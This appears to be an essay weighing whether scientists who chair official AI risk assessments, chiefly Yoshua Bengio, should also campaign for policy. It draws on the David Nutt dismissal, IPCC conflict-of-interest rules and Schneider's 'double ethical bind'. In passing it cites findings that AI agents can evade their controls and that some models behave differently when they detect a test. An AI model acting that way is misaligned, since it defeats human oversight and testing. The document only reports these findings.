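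Once people associate a finding with one side of a debate, the other side can reject it more easily. Suppose an assessment concludes that AI agents can evade their controls, and a minister who opposes regulation would rather not deal with it. Challenging the evidence would require experts and several months. If the assessment's chair has campaigned for licensing, the minister can point to that instead. The finding may be sound, but voters who can't judge the evidence have some reason to consider its source.

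A chair's campaigning can also harm the panel's other members. Most of the UN Panel's other members had no say in what Bengio signed before they met him, but if his campaigns make a government distrust the report, their work loses influence too. This seems a better argument for restraint than any worry about the chair's own reputation, which a chair is entitled to risk.

Only experiments can show whether people do react this way. What can be worked out beforehand is how a sensible listener *ought* to react.

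### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A listener thinks there is a 50% chance that some risk from AI is serious, and she is waiting for the chair of an assessment to say whether it is. A neutral chair says "serious" with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.2 if it is not. When he says it, she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, dividing the chance of a true alarm by the chance of any alarm:

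(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 82%

If there were 200 such risks and half were serious, the neutral chair would raise 110 alarms, 90 of them true and 20 false.

A committed chair, who has campaigned on the risk for years, misses fewer serious risks than a neutral chair but raises more false alarms. She calls a risk "serious" with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.5 if it is not. Over the same 200 risks, she raises 95 true alarms and 50 false ones, so a listener who hears one should raise the probability that the risk is serious to only 66%. If outside reviewers check her draft and cut her false alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.25, her warning becomes nearly as informative as the neutral chair's.

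| Chair | Says "serious" if it is | Says "serious" if it is not | Belief after "serious" | Belief after "not serious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
| Committed | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
| Committed, with outside review | 0.95 | 0.25 | 79% | 6% |

The last column is a small point in the committed chair's favour. When someone so ready to raise the alarm says there is no need for one, listeners should be slightly more reassured than if a neutral chair had said it. A chair known for thinking AI risks exaggerated would have the opposite problem, because listeners would give more weight to his warnings and less to his reassurances.

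The model assumes that the listener starts undecided, has no other evidence, knows how often each chair is wrong and reasons correctly from that. It also reduces a long report to one word. The review helps only if the listener knows about it and believes it works.

Its most important assumption is that committed scientists raise more false alarms. A scientist may have started campaigning because she looked hard at strong evidence, in which case her error rates could be as low as the neutral chair's. The right answer would then be 82%, and a listener who marked her down to 66% would be wrong. But the campaign would still have hurt her credibility, since it was the listener's only reason for marking her down.

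A listener who has never heard of the campaign can make the reverse mistake and be 82% confident in what a committed chair says when 66% would be right. The argument from confusion therefore concerns people who trust the report too much, while the argument from dismissal concerns people who trust it too little. Both kinds of people exist, and one report could reach both, but the same listener can't make both errors at once.

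The example only partly supports a ban on campaigning. With these numbers, replacing the committed chair with a neutral one gains 16 percentage points, but reviewing her draft gains 13. Supporters of a ban have to show that review is much weaker in practice, or that the listeners who matter won't give her credit for it.

### Who should decide

Governments ask an assessment's chair for facts, so she gets a hearing that other citizens don't. If she uses that hearing to promote a policy, her values count for more than theirs. Bengio knows far more than most people about how neural networks learn, but that doesn't mean he knows better than a nurse or a shopkeeper how much economic growth a country should give up for a lower chance of disaster. That depends on what people are willing to risk.

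Lackey argues that science in a democracy is an input and not the final word, and that citizens' wishes should drive the choice of policy. Pielke's stealth advocates bypass those wishes, because anyone who merely wants a different policy seems to be disputing the facts. The advocates therefore win a disagreement about values without having to argue for their own.

The argument is strong against experts who disguise their values and much weaker against those who declare them. When Bengio openly asks for licences, a government can refuse, and voters can see what it refused. He still has an advantage over other citizens, who don't get to address the Security Council, but so do other prominent people. Unlike them, he owes part of his prominence to chairing an official assessment, a job he was given on the understanding that he would inform governments without steering them.

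### Why the UN Panel recommends nothing

Bengio himself has made a good argument for separating science from policy. At the July press conference, reporters kept asking for recommendations. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, and that the UN had good reasons for dividing the work between the Panel and the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI policy. If the Panel made recommendations, he said, its work would become "very politicized", and this would pollute its ability to provide evidence.

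An AFP reporter pressed him with a comparison to the IPCC, which she said had mostly described and explained climate science thirty years ago. She said this hadn't worked and that many of the panel's experts had since joined the fight against climate change. She asked whether there wasn't a limit to what a panel could do without making recommendations.

Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different kinds of things, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary as a partial example, and said that people who had watched it had advised the Panel to keep the two clearly separate. But he also told her that he thinks scientists have to get involved in policy, and that many are active in policy discussions outside the UN, "and Maria and I are among them". He wanted the Panel to keep to establishing what is true, but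 accepted that the same scientists could argue for policies elsewhere.

### From the Panel to its co-chair

It is fair to ask whether an argument that stops the Panel from recommending policies should also stop its co-chair.

His point about politicisation concerns how governments respond, and it applies fairly well here because governments respond to people as well as documents. A government that would reject a report recommending licences might also reject a report whose co-chair recommends them elsewhere, particularly when newspapers give his title each time. Mila stresses that the Panel's members work in a personal capacity. That protects them from their employers, but it also means that readers have to trust each member without an institution behind them.

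The point about distortion applies partly to individuals too. If mixing truth with preferences distorts it, that could happen in one person's thinking as easily as in a committee. Bengio would presumably agree, since he has said that anyone can be biased, himself included. He can't set aside his view of licensing when he edits a chapter.

The Panel's 40 members would have to agree on licensing before recommending it. Members who opposed it would then have a reason to understate the findings that supported it, and members who favoured it would have a reason to exaggerate them, so bargaining over policy would affect how the Panel reported the science. Bengio can give a speech in his own name without this bargaining. His colleagues would also have to accept his preferences before those preferences could affect the Panel's text. Ressa told reporters that the most contested findings had needed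 the most evidence and the most negotiation, and that what survived was "the minimum we all agree on".

A recommendation from the Panel, unlike a speech by one of its members, would also compete with the Global Dialogue, where governments look for agreement on policy.

Bengio's reasoning gives him some cause to hold back, though less than it gives the Panel, mainly because of how outsiders will take the report. His reasoning would be stronger if the settings were easy to tell apart. At the press conference, Ressa was asked what would happen if governments ignored the report. She said that she was now "speaking not as a panel chair", and that it would then be up to citizens. She was careful to say that she had changed roles, but she was at the launch of the Panel's own report as its co-chair, and by the next question she was speaking for the Panel again.

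### The dismissal of David Nutt

In 2009 a British minister enforced the strict rule. Britain sorts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C according to harm, and the maximum sentences for possession at the time were seven, five and two years. An independent committee of experts, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, advises the home secretary on how to classify them. In 2008 it recommended leaving cannabis in class C. Jacqui Smith, the home secretary, accepted the rest of its report but moved cannabis up to class B. She told Parliament that she had considered public perception and the needs of the police, and that where the harm was in doubt she would err on the side of caution.

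David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist and the council's chair, gave a lecture at King's College London in July 2009. The published version, *Estimating drug harms* (2009), compared the risks of cannabis with those of legal drugs. People who smoked cannabis were about 2.6 times as likely as others to have a psychotic-like experience, while tobacco smokers were 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. To prevent one episode of schizophrenia, the government would have to stop about 5,000 men in their early twenties from ever using cannabis. Nutt also said that those who wanted ecstasy moved to a lower class had "won the intellectual argument".

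The lecture came out in print that October, and on the 30th Alan Johnson, who had succeeded Smith, asked Nutt to step down. *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009) quotes Johnson's letter: "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy." A few days later Johnson told *The Guardian* that he had not sacked Nutt for his views. According to Corbyn's follow-up, *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (2009), the reason was that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". In a television interview that Smith (2009) quoted on the website LabourList, Johnson said: "You can do one or the other, you can't do both."

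Nutt replied that he had been doing his job. He told Corbyn that his remit was to help the government and Parliament do the right thing about drugs and health. If he and his council thought the government was being ambiguous about how toxic certain drugs were, he said, he should tell them. He accepted that advice and policy were different, but said they overlapped and that keeping scientists out of the overlap would devalue what they had to offer.

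The cannabis figures are hard to call campaigning. The government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, agreed that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol and tobacco and called the evidence "absolutely clear cut", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Britain* (2009). Keeping cannabis in class C was a recommendation, but it was the council's official advice, which a home secretary had requested. Only the remark about ecstasy sounds much like advocacy. Nutt was therefore a milder case than Bengio, who has called for measures that neither of his panels proposed.

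Johnson's complaint about confusion was stronger. In *Scientific Advice and Government*, an open letter challenging Johnson, the Labour MP Lynne Jones (2009) reports that he told the Commons Nutt had not made it clear that he was speaking for himself. Jones cited the lecture's organiser, who said that Nutt never mentioned being the council's chair. Yet in the printed text, which may differ from what he said in the hall, Nutt calls the council "we" and presents its conclusions and its opinion poll as "our" work. A reader could easily have taken the text for the council's view, and on cannabis it did give the council's view.

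The think tank Civitas, in *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009), defended Nutt's dismissal and saw no reason for it to deter other scientists from advising governments. *Warning*, from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which published the lecture, reports that five members of the council resigned. In its next annual report, the council called the episode "destabilising". Its members were unpaid, so a minister could do little to keep them if they no longer thought the government wanted their advice.

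### The UK principles of scientific advice

The government responded by writing down the rules. The British Ecological Society's *Principles on Scientific Advice to Government Published* quotes the first draft, from December 2009, which stated that ministers and advisers should "work together to reach a shared position". Scientists protested because an adviser who must agree with the minister is not independent. Chemistry World reported that Beddington told a parliamentary committee he didn't think a shared position was "remotely appropriate". The government dropped the phrase "shared position".

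The final *Principles of scientific advice to government* came out on 24 March 2010. Under them, advisers may publish their research, talk to the media independently of the government, and make their advice public even when it appears to conflict with policy. In return, they should respect the government's democratic mandate to weigh things other than science, and make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should explain publicly why they have rejected scientific advice, and should normally meet the advisory committee's chair before rejecting its advice on an important matter.

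The principles do not require advisers to choose "one or the other", and they do not mention campaigning. They address Johnson's worry about confusion by requiring advisers to say in what capacity they are speaking. They would have protected most of what Nutt did if he had been clearer about the capacity in which he spoke.

They also contain a clause that neither side should "act to undermine mutual trust", which Beddington said was there because of the Nutt case. Corbyn (2010) reported in *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* that the clause had survived a protest by eminent academics. Their objection is understandable, because an adviser can control whether he says in what capacity he is speaking, but not whether a minister still trusts him. Beddington said that in future, after a serious loss of trust, the chief scientific adviser or the science minister would be consulted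 before any dismissal, which had apparently not happened with Nutt. The principles are not legally binding, but they have lasted, and the government annexed them to its *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021).

### How the rule can silence a finding

Before the government moved cannabis to class B, a scientist who said it was less harmful than other class B drugs was giving advice. After the move, saying the same thing meant criticising government policy. Under Johnson's version of the rule, that made Nutt a campaigner rather than an adviser, even though his evidence had not changed.

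A government that dislikes a finding can therefore adopt a policy that conflicts with it and treat anyone who repeats the finding as an opponent, without disputing the evidence. Johnson could say he respected Nutt's views and still dismiss him, because the charge was about Nutt's conduct. The rule is also one-sided when a minister enforces it, since ministers are unlikely to sack an adviser for campaigning in favour of government policy, though this would confuse the public just as much.

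The danger to AI assessments depends on who appoints the chair. Britain alone commissioned Bengio to lead the Safety Report, much as a home secretary appoints the chair of the drugs council. The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel, so no single government could dismiss him from it as Johnson dismissed Nutt. A government could still accuse a co-chair of activism. If it announced that companies had their AI agents under control, for example, a co-chair who repeated the Panel's September findings would be contradicting official policy.

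Supporters of separation can avoid most of this by defining a campaign by what the scientist asks for rather than by who objects to it. A chair could then repeat and explain the findings as often as she liked, including to governments that had rejected them, but could not promote a policy of her own while in the post, even one the government favoured. Someone other than the offended minister would have to judge complaints. Under this rule, Nutt could have given nearly all of his lecture. Bengio could have told the Security Council what AI agents did in July, but he would have had to leave out his proposals for licences and compulsory insurance.

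## The case for scientists who assess and also campaign

Defenders of the dual role would consider it a serious loss if those proposals were left out. The Security Council would have heard what the AI agents did from someone who understands them unusually well, but he would have given it no advice about what to do. Whether that matters depends on what scientists owe the public. Scientists who both research a danger and campaign about it have debated that question for decades, mostly in climate science and conservation.

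### The duty to warn

The chemist Sherwood Rowland spoke out against chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, before anyone knew for certain what the damage to the ozone layer would do, because the danger seemed to him too serious to wait and see. In *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists*, Nelson and Vucetich (2009) turn his reasoning into a formal argument. They argue that every citizen ought to speak out against great harm to society as best they can, and that scientists probably have a greater duty than other citizens because they understand the relevant facts better than most. Since the harm may be done by the time it is certain, they treat uncertainty as a reason for scientists to speak, although many people give it as a reason to keep quiet.

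Many climate scientists feel this duty. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, report interviews from 2018 with 47 experts in the United States and Britain, some of whom thought that "sounding the alarm" was their job both as experts and as citizens. Others feared that campaigning would bias their science, or that campaigners would abuse their authority by speaking on subjects outside their expertise. Both groups thought they were protecting the integrity of science. The researchers found some interviewees through others, so the study can't show how common each view is.

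Bengio gives more personal reasons. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he traces his change of direction to ChatGPT, which made him realise that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, writes that Bengio could no longer hide behind the thought that serious risks were far off. Bengio told him that he wanted his children to have a future and a democracy to live in, and that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him. He said that "deciding I would do something about it" saved him from his anxiety.

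In that interview, he used the 1% figure to argue for research into safer AI rather than for a law. Taken literally, a 1% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of about 80 million lives, which would justify a lot of research even if it had only a modest chance of working. The figure is a weaker argument for any particular law, because a badly chosen law could raise the risk.

Another reason Bengio campaigns on policy is that people could use even an obedient AI to seize power. He has become more confident that researchers can stop AI from pursuing goals of its own, but he told Wiblin that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was now probably more likely than a loss of control. He made a similar point to Fortune (2026), saying that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". He wants international agreements because no laboratory can prevent such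 misuse.

But the duty to warn doesn't fully justify his campaigning. When he presented the UN Panel's report in July, he told reporters that AI might soon be designing its own successors and, according to the United Nations transcript, said "my role is to raise a warning here". He could give that warning as co-chair without proposing anything. To justify campaigning, defenders have to add that a scientist who has thought hard about remedies also has a duty to share those thoughts with the public.

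### Scientists as citizens

Nelson, an environmental philosopher, and Vucetich, an ecologist who studies wolves, think the duty to warn is too narrow because it applies only when a scientist sees great harm coming. They broke down the arguments they found on both sides into premises and conclusions, and judged only one robustly sound.

The argument starts from the claim that good citizens ought to promote what they have good reason to think is right. Scientists are citizens first. Campaigning may sometimes conflict with their scientific work, but the conflict is rarely serious enough to cancel the obligation, so they should campaign. Nelson and Vucetich add that the advocacy must be justified and transparent. To justify it, a scientist must set out her whole argument, including the values it rests on, so that anyone can check it. To be transparent, she must use only arguments she believes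 are sound, even if a worse one would persuade more people.

They also answer the complaint that experts have an unfair advantage over other citizens. Nobody tells a philanthropist to campaign without her money, they write, so nobody should tell a scholar to campaign without her knowledge. This argument works for what Bengio knows about neural networks, but not for his position as co-chair of the UN Panel. The UN gave him that position for a particular purpose, so using it to campaign would be like a philanthropist spending somebody else's money on her cause.

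Their definition of advocacy is broad enough to include assessing a policy as well as promoting one. Pielke's honest broker would therefore be an advocate, and so would anyone who wrote the policy options that Bengio thinks are missing. This breadth makes it easier to accept their claim that scientists can hardly avoid advocacy, but a chair could still avoid asking the Security Council for licences.

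Nelson and Vucetich were also writing about scientists in general, not about people who lead official assessments, and they accept that special circumstances can justify exceptions. Judges seem to be an exception. They use judges to show that a person can be committed to justice and still rule impartially, but many countries expect judges to stay out of political campaigns, and few people think this makes judges bad citizens. The chair of an assessment is arguably closer to a judge than to an ordinary researcher.

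Defenders can reply that keeping quiet would be a much larger sacrifice than it sounds. If Bengio had to do so from his appointment to the Safety Report until his term on the UN Panel ends in early 2029, he would miss more than five years of debate, while governments may be settling many of the main rules for AI.

### What silence does

A scientist who stays out of the debate may still affect its result. Nelson and Vucetich argue that her silence usually amounts to "implicit, but powerful, support" for whatever policy the most powerful people favour. They compare this silence to being neutral about child abuse, which they say guarantees that the abuse goes on.

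If AI scientists stayed silent, companies that prefer to develop powerful models without the licences Bengio wants would benefit. Their executives will keep speaking whatever scientists do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed the same Security Council meeting as Bengio, and no one expected him to be neutral. The ecologist Mark Hixon, whom Nelson and Vucetich quote, warned that academics who withdraw from advocacy leave it to people with less technical knowledge and "often, less objective motives".

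The comparison with child abuse assumes more agreement than exists in AI. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of licensing, so they would see no harm if scientists' silence left governments without it. And if one chair stopped campaigning, Hinton and many other scientists would continue. The argument therefore works well against a general custom that scientists should stay out of politics, but it is much weaker against a rule that binds two or three people for a fixed term.

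### Who would be left to do the work

A ban on campaigning would also affect who took the job. People who have spent years studying whether AI can escape human control usually have views on what to do about it, and some have already published them. If the UN had excluded everyone with a record of campaigning, it would have lost both the Panel's current co-chairs.

A ban that applied only during the appointment would be milder, but it would still force scientists to choose between assessing and campaigning. Bengio told Wiblin that he spends almost all his time on LawZero's research, apart from his policy work. He might well have refused a post that required him to give up the policy work, and if he had accepted, he would have had to leave the public debate. Even without a ban, some scientists hold back from campaigning, and Messling (2020) notes in *How can climate scientists engage in policy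 advocacy* that the mere suspicion of bias can be enough to deter them.

Defenders can add that such a ban would restrict the wrong people. It would stop Bengio from asking for licences but would not affect a company employee who said nothing about policy while her employer lobbied against licences. Over time, a panel might lose members with declared convictions and keep those with commercial interests.

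This is a serious problem for a ban on campaigning by all members. It is less serious if the ban covers only the chair, since at least one of the many other experts who worked on the 2026 Safety Report could presumably have led it without campaigning. But the report would probably have received less attention without Bengio, which would have been a loss to anyone who wanted governments to read it.

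### Open and hidden convictions

A chair who agrees to stop campaigning still has her opinions. If Bengio had never mentioned licences in public, he might have judged the evidence the same way, and readers could not have allowed for his views. When a chair keeps her opinions private, everyone is in the position of the listener in the worked example who had never heard of the committed chair's campaign and so trusted her warning too much.

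This is a good argument for disclosure, but a scientist can disclose her views without campaigning for them. She could publish a page saying what she thinks governments should do and who pays for her work, and then say no more until her term ended. Bengio's page would have to include LawZero's recent funding. According to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, Canada and Germany jointly awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars on 16 September 2026. Five days later, the UN Panel published its brief on loss of control, a problem that LawZero exists to solve. The award is no reason to think the brief was wrong, but a careful reader would want to know about it.

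Campaigning for her opinions may also commit the chair to them more deeply than declaring them would. After telling the Security Council that AI needs licences, she might find it embarrassing to sign a report suggesting that licences don't work. Review by colleagues who disagree with her is the best protection against this, and chairs who campaign need it more than chairs who don't.

### Being honest and being effective

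Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, wrote popular books and appeared before Congress dozens of times to discuss climate change and advocate solutions. In a journal editorial, Schneider (1988) described the "double ethical bind" this put him in. Scientists, he wrote, filled their public comments with caveats out of loyalty to the scientific method. But most also wanted to make the world better, and that meant promoting their own world view. He wrote that anyone doing so must first openly admit their values.

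The next year he explained the problem to *Discover* magazine in words critics were still quoting in the 1990s. As scientists, he said, he and his colleagues had to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". As human beings, they wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they needed public support and a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and make little mention of any doubts. He added that no formula could solve this and that each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, which he said "I hope" means "being both".

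Critics who quoted Schneider usually left out his last line. In 1996, Julian Simon, a critic of environmental pessimism, wrongly wrote in the American Physical Society's newspaper that Schneider had told scientists to "consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue had gone to print. In his reply, Schneider (1996) objected that even the corrected quotation was misleading without the last line. He said he had been complaining about soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. The full passage supports this, although "we have to" sounds as if he accepted the need for scary scenarios, and a reader who stopped there could misunderstand him in good faith.

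As remedies, Schneider proposed that scientists look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they back up their short statements with articles and books that explain the doubts in full. He also urged them to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice of values. A campaigning chair could use that distinction in almost any speech. Still, Schneider thought advocacy had drawbacks. Stanford University reported that in 2001 he asked a seminar whether "scientific advocate" was an oxymoron, and said that twenty years earlier the answer would have been a resounding yes.

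### A continuum from science to advocacy

Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, took up Schneider's problem in a 2014 essay. He proposed that scientists think of science and advocacy as two ends of a continuum. As a scientist moves towards advocacy, her world view has more influence on her judgements. The risk to her professional standing tends to grow, and so does the uncertainty, because she has to rely on additional models or decisions.

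Statements about AI fall along the same line. "Some models behave differently when they detect a test" is near the scientific end. "Current tests cannot show that a model is safe enough" is further along, since it depends on how much safety people want. "Governments should require licences" is close to the other end, because it also depends on how well licences would work and what people would give up to have them.

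In a blog post about the essay, *The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy*, Donner wrote that the only wrong position is one "assigned by others or chosen without careful reflection". This permissive rule suits independent researchers better than the chair of an assessment, whose mandate assigns her a position near the scientific end, although she did choose to accept it. His continuum also makes the roles of chair and campaigner hard to separate cleanly, because it has no obvious dividing point between them.

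Donner (2014), in *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement*, wants scientists to examine their own motives as rigorously as their data and to make their biases "explicit and separate from scientific findings". He thinks Pielke's honest broker faces the same problem. When Donner complained on Twitter that a newspaper article by Pielke about hurricanes was misleading, Pielke cheerfully admitted that his 700 words left out most aspects of hurricane preparation.

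### Saying in which capacity one speaks

Defenders of the dual role rely on scientists to say which job they are doing. Before the launch of the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio discussed its findings with Transformer. According to the article, he was speaking "not in his role as chair of the report but as an AI researcher" when he went on to say that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, and compared it with the management of nuclear risks. Maria Ressa made a similar switch at the UN press conference in July, when she stepped out of her role as co-chair to talk about what citizens could do.

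An announcement like this is only part of a clean separation, which would require a scientist to do four things:

- She says in which capacity she is speaking whenever she moves from findings to proposals, and again when she moves back.
- She keeps the findings apart from her preferences, so that a listener who rejects her policy can still accept her evidence.
- She leaves her official title out of her campaigns, and asks hosts and editors to do the same.
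- She expresses the same degree of uncertainty as a campaigner as she does when presenting the assessment.

Outsiders can check the last of these most easily, by comparing what she says on different public occasions. If she sounds unsure at the press conference and certain at the rally, she is misleading one of her audiences. Bengio has been fairly consistent. In July he told reporters that AI progress might stall within a month or continue exponentially. He said he was "agnostic" about the view of some people in AI companies that AI might be designing its own successors within two years. In April, speaking for himself, he had argued for precaution on the grounds that the outcome was very uncertain, not that disaster was coming. His warning to the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" was stronger, though it covered more kinds of danger.

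He has met the other conditions less consistently. He told Transformer in what capacity he was speaking, but he gave the interview to publicise the report he chaired, so his title was bound to appear. At the Security Council, he left his title out of his text but did not say that he was speaking only for himself.

### When headlines drop the disclaimer

Few people may see the disclaimer. Transformer's headline quotes Bengio as saying that the ball is in policymakers' hands, and the line below it identifies him as the report's chair. The disclaimer that he was speaking as a researcher comes much further down. Donner admits that scientists are lucky if members of the public "read the whole op-ed".

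Other coverage leaves out both the official title and the disclaimer. *Davos 2026* (Sharma, 2026), an article in Business Today, called Bengio a "Godfather of AI" while he was chairing the Safety Report. In July, GZERO Media interviewed him in Geneva and introduced him as a "pioneering AI researcher", though he had just presented the UN Panel's first report. The September interview in The Straits Times, in which he called for treaties, identified him as a Montreal professor and the founder of LawZero, but not as the Panel's co-chair. These few examples don't show how often such omissions happen.

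The coverage gives defenders some support. A reader is unlikely to mistake Bengio's opinions for the findings of a panel that the article never mentions, and the coverage suggests that he would get plenty of attention without his official posts. But it also weakens the argument that people can allow for an open advocate's views. A minister who wants to dismiss the report will certainly know that its co-chair campaigns, but someone who reads about the campaigning in a newspaper and later reads the report will allow for his views only if she knows that he is the co-chair.

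Nelson and Vucetich would blame the people who drop the disclaimer. In their view, a scientist who has been open and honest has met her obligations, and people who still refuse to trust her are at fault. Schneider's experience partly supports this view. He said what he meant in his last line, and his critics cut it off. He could have avoided this only by saying nothing, which seems a lot to ask of him because others misquote him. Defenders can also point out that scientists write assessments mainly for officials, who can read the full text and usually know who is speaking.

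This is a fair defence when editors change a scientist's words, but Bengio wrote his own speech for the Security Council. He could have said in it that he spoke for himself and not for the UN Panel, and every government in the room would have heard that, even if newspapers left it out.

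## The case that neutrality belongs to the institution

If Bengio had told the Security Council that he spoke only for himself, the diplomats would have known whose proposals they were hearing, but not whether his opinions had affected the Panel's brief. Another defence of the dual role addresses that worry. Like Pielke's preference for committees, it rests on the assumption that everyone has biases, so a panel needs procedures that stop any one person's opinions from deciding the findings.

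A panel preparing a chapter on whether existing safeguards can contain AI agents could give it to authors who disagree about licensing, so that they challenge each other's loose claims. Outside reviewers then read the draft, and the authors have to answer their comments. If someone still thinks the chapter is wrong, the report prints the objection. These steps deal mainly with opinions. The usual checks for money and jobs are declarations of interest, where authors list anything they could gain from the result, and recusal, where an author with a stake in a question takes no part in deciding it.

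If all this works, a chair can campaign for licences and still lead a fair report, because her colleagues can overrule her.

### What balance can correct

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 40 members of a panel each estimate the chance that a certain safeguard will fail. The chair, who campaigns for tighter rules, says 60%, and the other 39 say 40%. If everyone counts equally, the panel's average is:

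(39 × 40% + 60%) ÷ 40 = 40.5%

The chair has moved the result by half a percentage point. But if she has the last word on the text, and her estimate therefore counts as much as everyone else's combined, the result is 50%. A panel whose chair had never campaigned would also reach 50% if whoever picked the members had given half the seats to people who estimate 60%.

Real panels argue over wording and rarely average numbers, so the chair of a 40-member panel may have more than a fortieth of the influence if they are persuasive, even without formal powers. A balanced panel can also be wrong, since the chair may be right and the other 39 members mistaken. Balance can only stop one person's opinion from becoming the group's, and how well it does that depends on the chair's power and who picks the members.

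### How the climate panel got its rules

When the UK government published the Safety Report's guiding principles, it said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only after a controversy about its chair.

Rajendra Pachauri had a dual role much like Bengio's. He became chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2002 while running The Energy and Resources Institute, a research organisation in New Delhi. In 2008 he urged people to eat less meat, starting with one meatless day a week. In 2009 he said that as chair he could not take a position on how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere should hold, but that as a human being he fully supported a limit of 350 parts per million, which the world had already passed.

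Pachauri also advised several banks and companies with an interest in climate policy, and late in 2009 *The Sunday Telegraph* questioned his business ties. He replied that the fees went to his institute. The institute hired the accountants KPMG to review his finances, and they found no evidence that he had profited personally. The newspaper apologised in 2010. By then the IPCC had also admitted that its 2007 report greatly exaggerated how soon the Himalayan glaciers might disappear.

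In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the climate panel worked. In its report that August, the council judged the assessment process successful overall but noted that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors. It recommended that the IPCC adopt one, limit the chair to a single assessment, and have the editors who oversee each chapter's review make sure that genuine controversies appeared in the text.

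The reviewers also noted that IPCC leaders had drawn criticism for statements like Pachauri's, which seemed to advocate particular climate policies. They thought advocacy could only hurt the panel's credibility, and asked for guidelines on who could speak for the IPCC and how to stay within its reports and mandate. After examining the best-known assessment process in the world, the council wanted both stronger procedures and more restraint from the IPCC's leaders. This is awkward for anyone who thinks good procedures make a chair's public conduct unimportant.

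### A strong view and a conflict of interest

The policy the IPCC adopted in 2011 separates bias from conflict of interest. Bias is a strongly held point of view, and the IPCC manages it by choosing authors with different perspectives. A conflict of interest exists only if the person could gain personally. In the policy's words, holding a view that one believes to be correct but "does not stand to gain from personally is not a conflict of interest".

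Under the policy, authors may have to declare seats on the boards of non-profit or advocacy groups, though such ties are not necessarily conflicts. Signing a petition would therefore not give a scientist a conflict. If she sat on the board of the group that organised it, she might have to declare the seat, and someone else would decide whether it mattered.

Applied to people who work on the AI assessments, the distinction looks like this:

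| Example | What it is | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio's call for licences | A policy view | Co-authors and reviewers who disagree with him |
| Kapoor's wariness of licences | A policy view | Co-authors and reviewers who disagree with him |
| Barral's job at Google DeepMind | A financial interest | Declaration, and recusal from passages about her employer |
| Bengio's post as co-president of LawZero | An institutional interest | Declaration, and recusal from judgements about funding research like LawZero's |

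LawZero is the hardest of these to judge. A UN brief that warns about loss of control could make governments more willing to fund the kind of research LawZero does, although the brief itself awards no money. A conflict-of-interest committee would have to decide whether that benefit is direct enough to count as a conflict. Bengio's interest in LawZero is separate from his campaigning, since he would have it even if he had never campaigned, and he would presumably still want licences if he left.

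Reputation fits neither category well. A scientist who has argued for years that AI is dangerous would lose standing if it turned out to be fairly safe, and no declaration form covers that. The IPCC's approach relies on colleagues to correct for this, which is reasonable as long as they are able to.

### The chair's power over the Safety Report

Bengio's colleagues on the *International AI Safety Report* could advise him but not outvote him. Under the procedures the UK government published for the first two editions, the chair had final authority over the report's scope, choice of writers and content, "including wording in the final version". Governments' nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback, but according to the UK government's membership page for the report, they also undertook to promote the findings in their own countries, a duty that fits poorly with criticising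 the draft.

This arrangement makes sense because a chair with the last word can refuse when a government asks her to soften a finding. But it does nothing to protect the text from the chair. In the invented example, the Safety Report is closer to the panel that reached 50% than to the one that reached 40.5%, although Bengio's many writers and advisers must have influenced him somewhat.

The procedures did allow for disagreement. In a notice about them, also titled *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK government said the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The report could note dissenting views if attempts at consensus failed.

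Ireland's representative on the advisory panel used this provision in the interim edition of May 2024. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) quote the dissent as a "concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative" in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper that came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group. They call the edition "sober yet prudent".

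Bengio deserves credit for including the objection in a report whose every word he controlled. But the objection was to the report's tone, which is where a campaigner's opinions could most easily get in, because each sentence can be accurate while the whole is too gloomy. Tone is also harder for reviewers to correct than a wrong number, since they have to persuade the person who set it rather than point to the right figure. And readers can't tell from a one-line dissent which passages the dissenter would have changed.

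Accounts differ on who wrote the rules. Pouget and colleagues say that Britain established them unilaterally and gave the chair full editorial control. The UK government (2025) says that the chair and the advisory panel agreed to the rules. Both could be true if the panel accepted what Britain had drafted. Either way, the chair was among those who agreed to the extent of his own powers.

A future edition could limit those powers without giving governments a veto, for example by having an editor who disagrees with the chair about policy decide whether the authors have answered each reviewer properly.

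### How the UN checked its members

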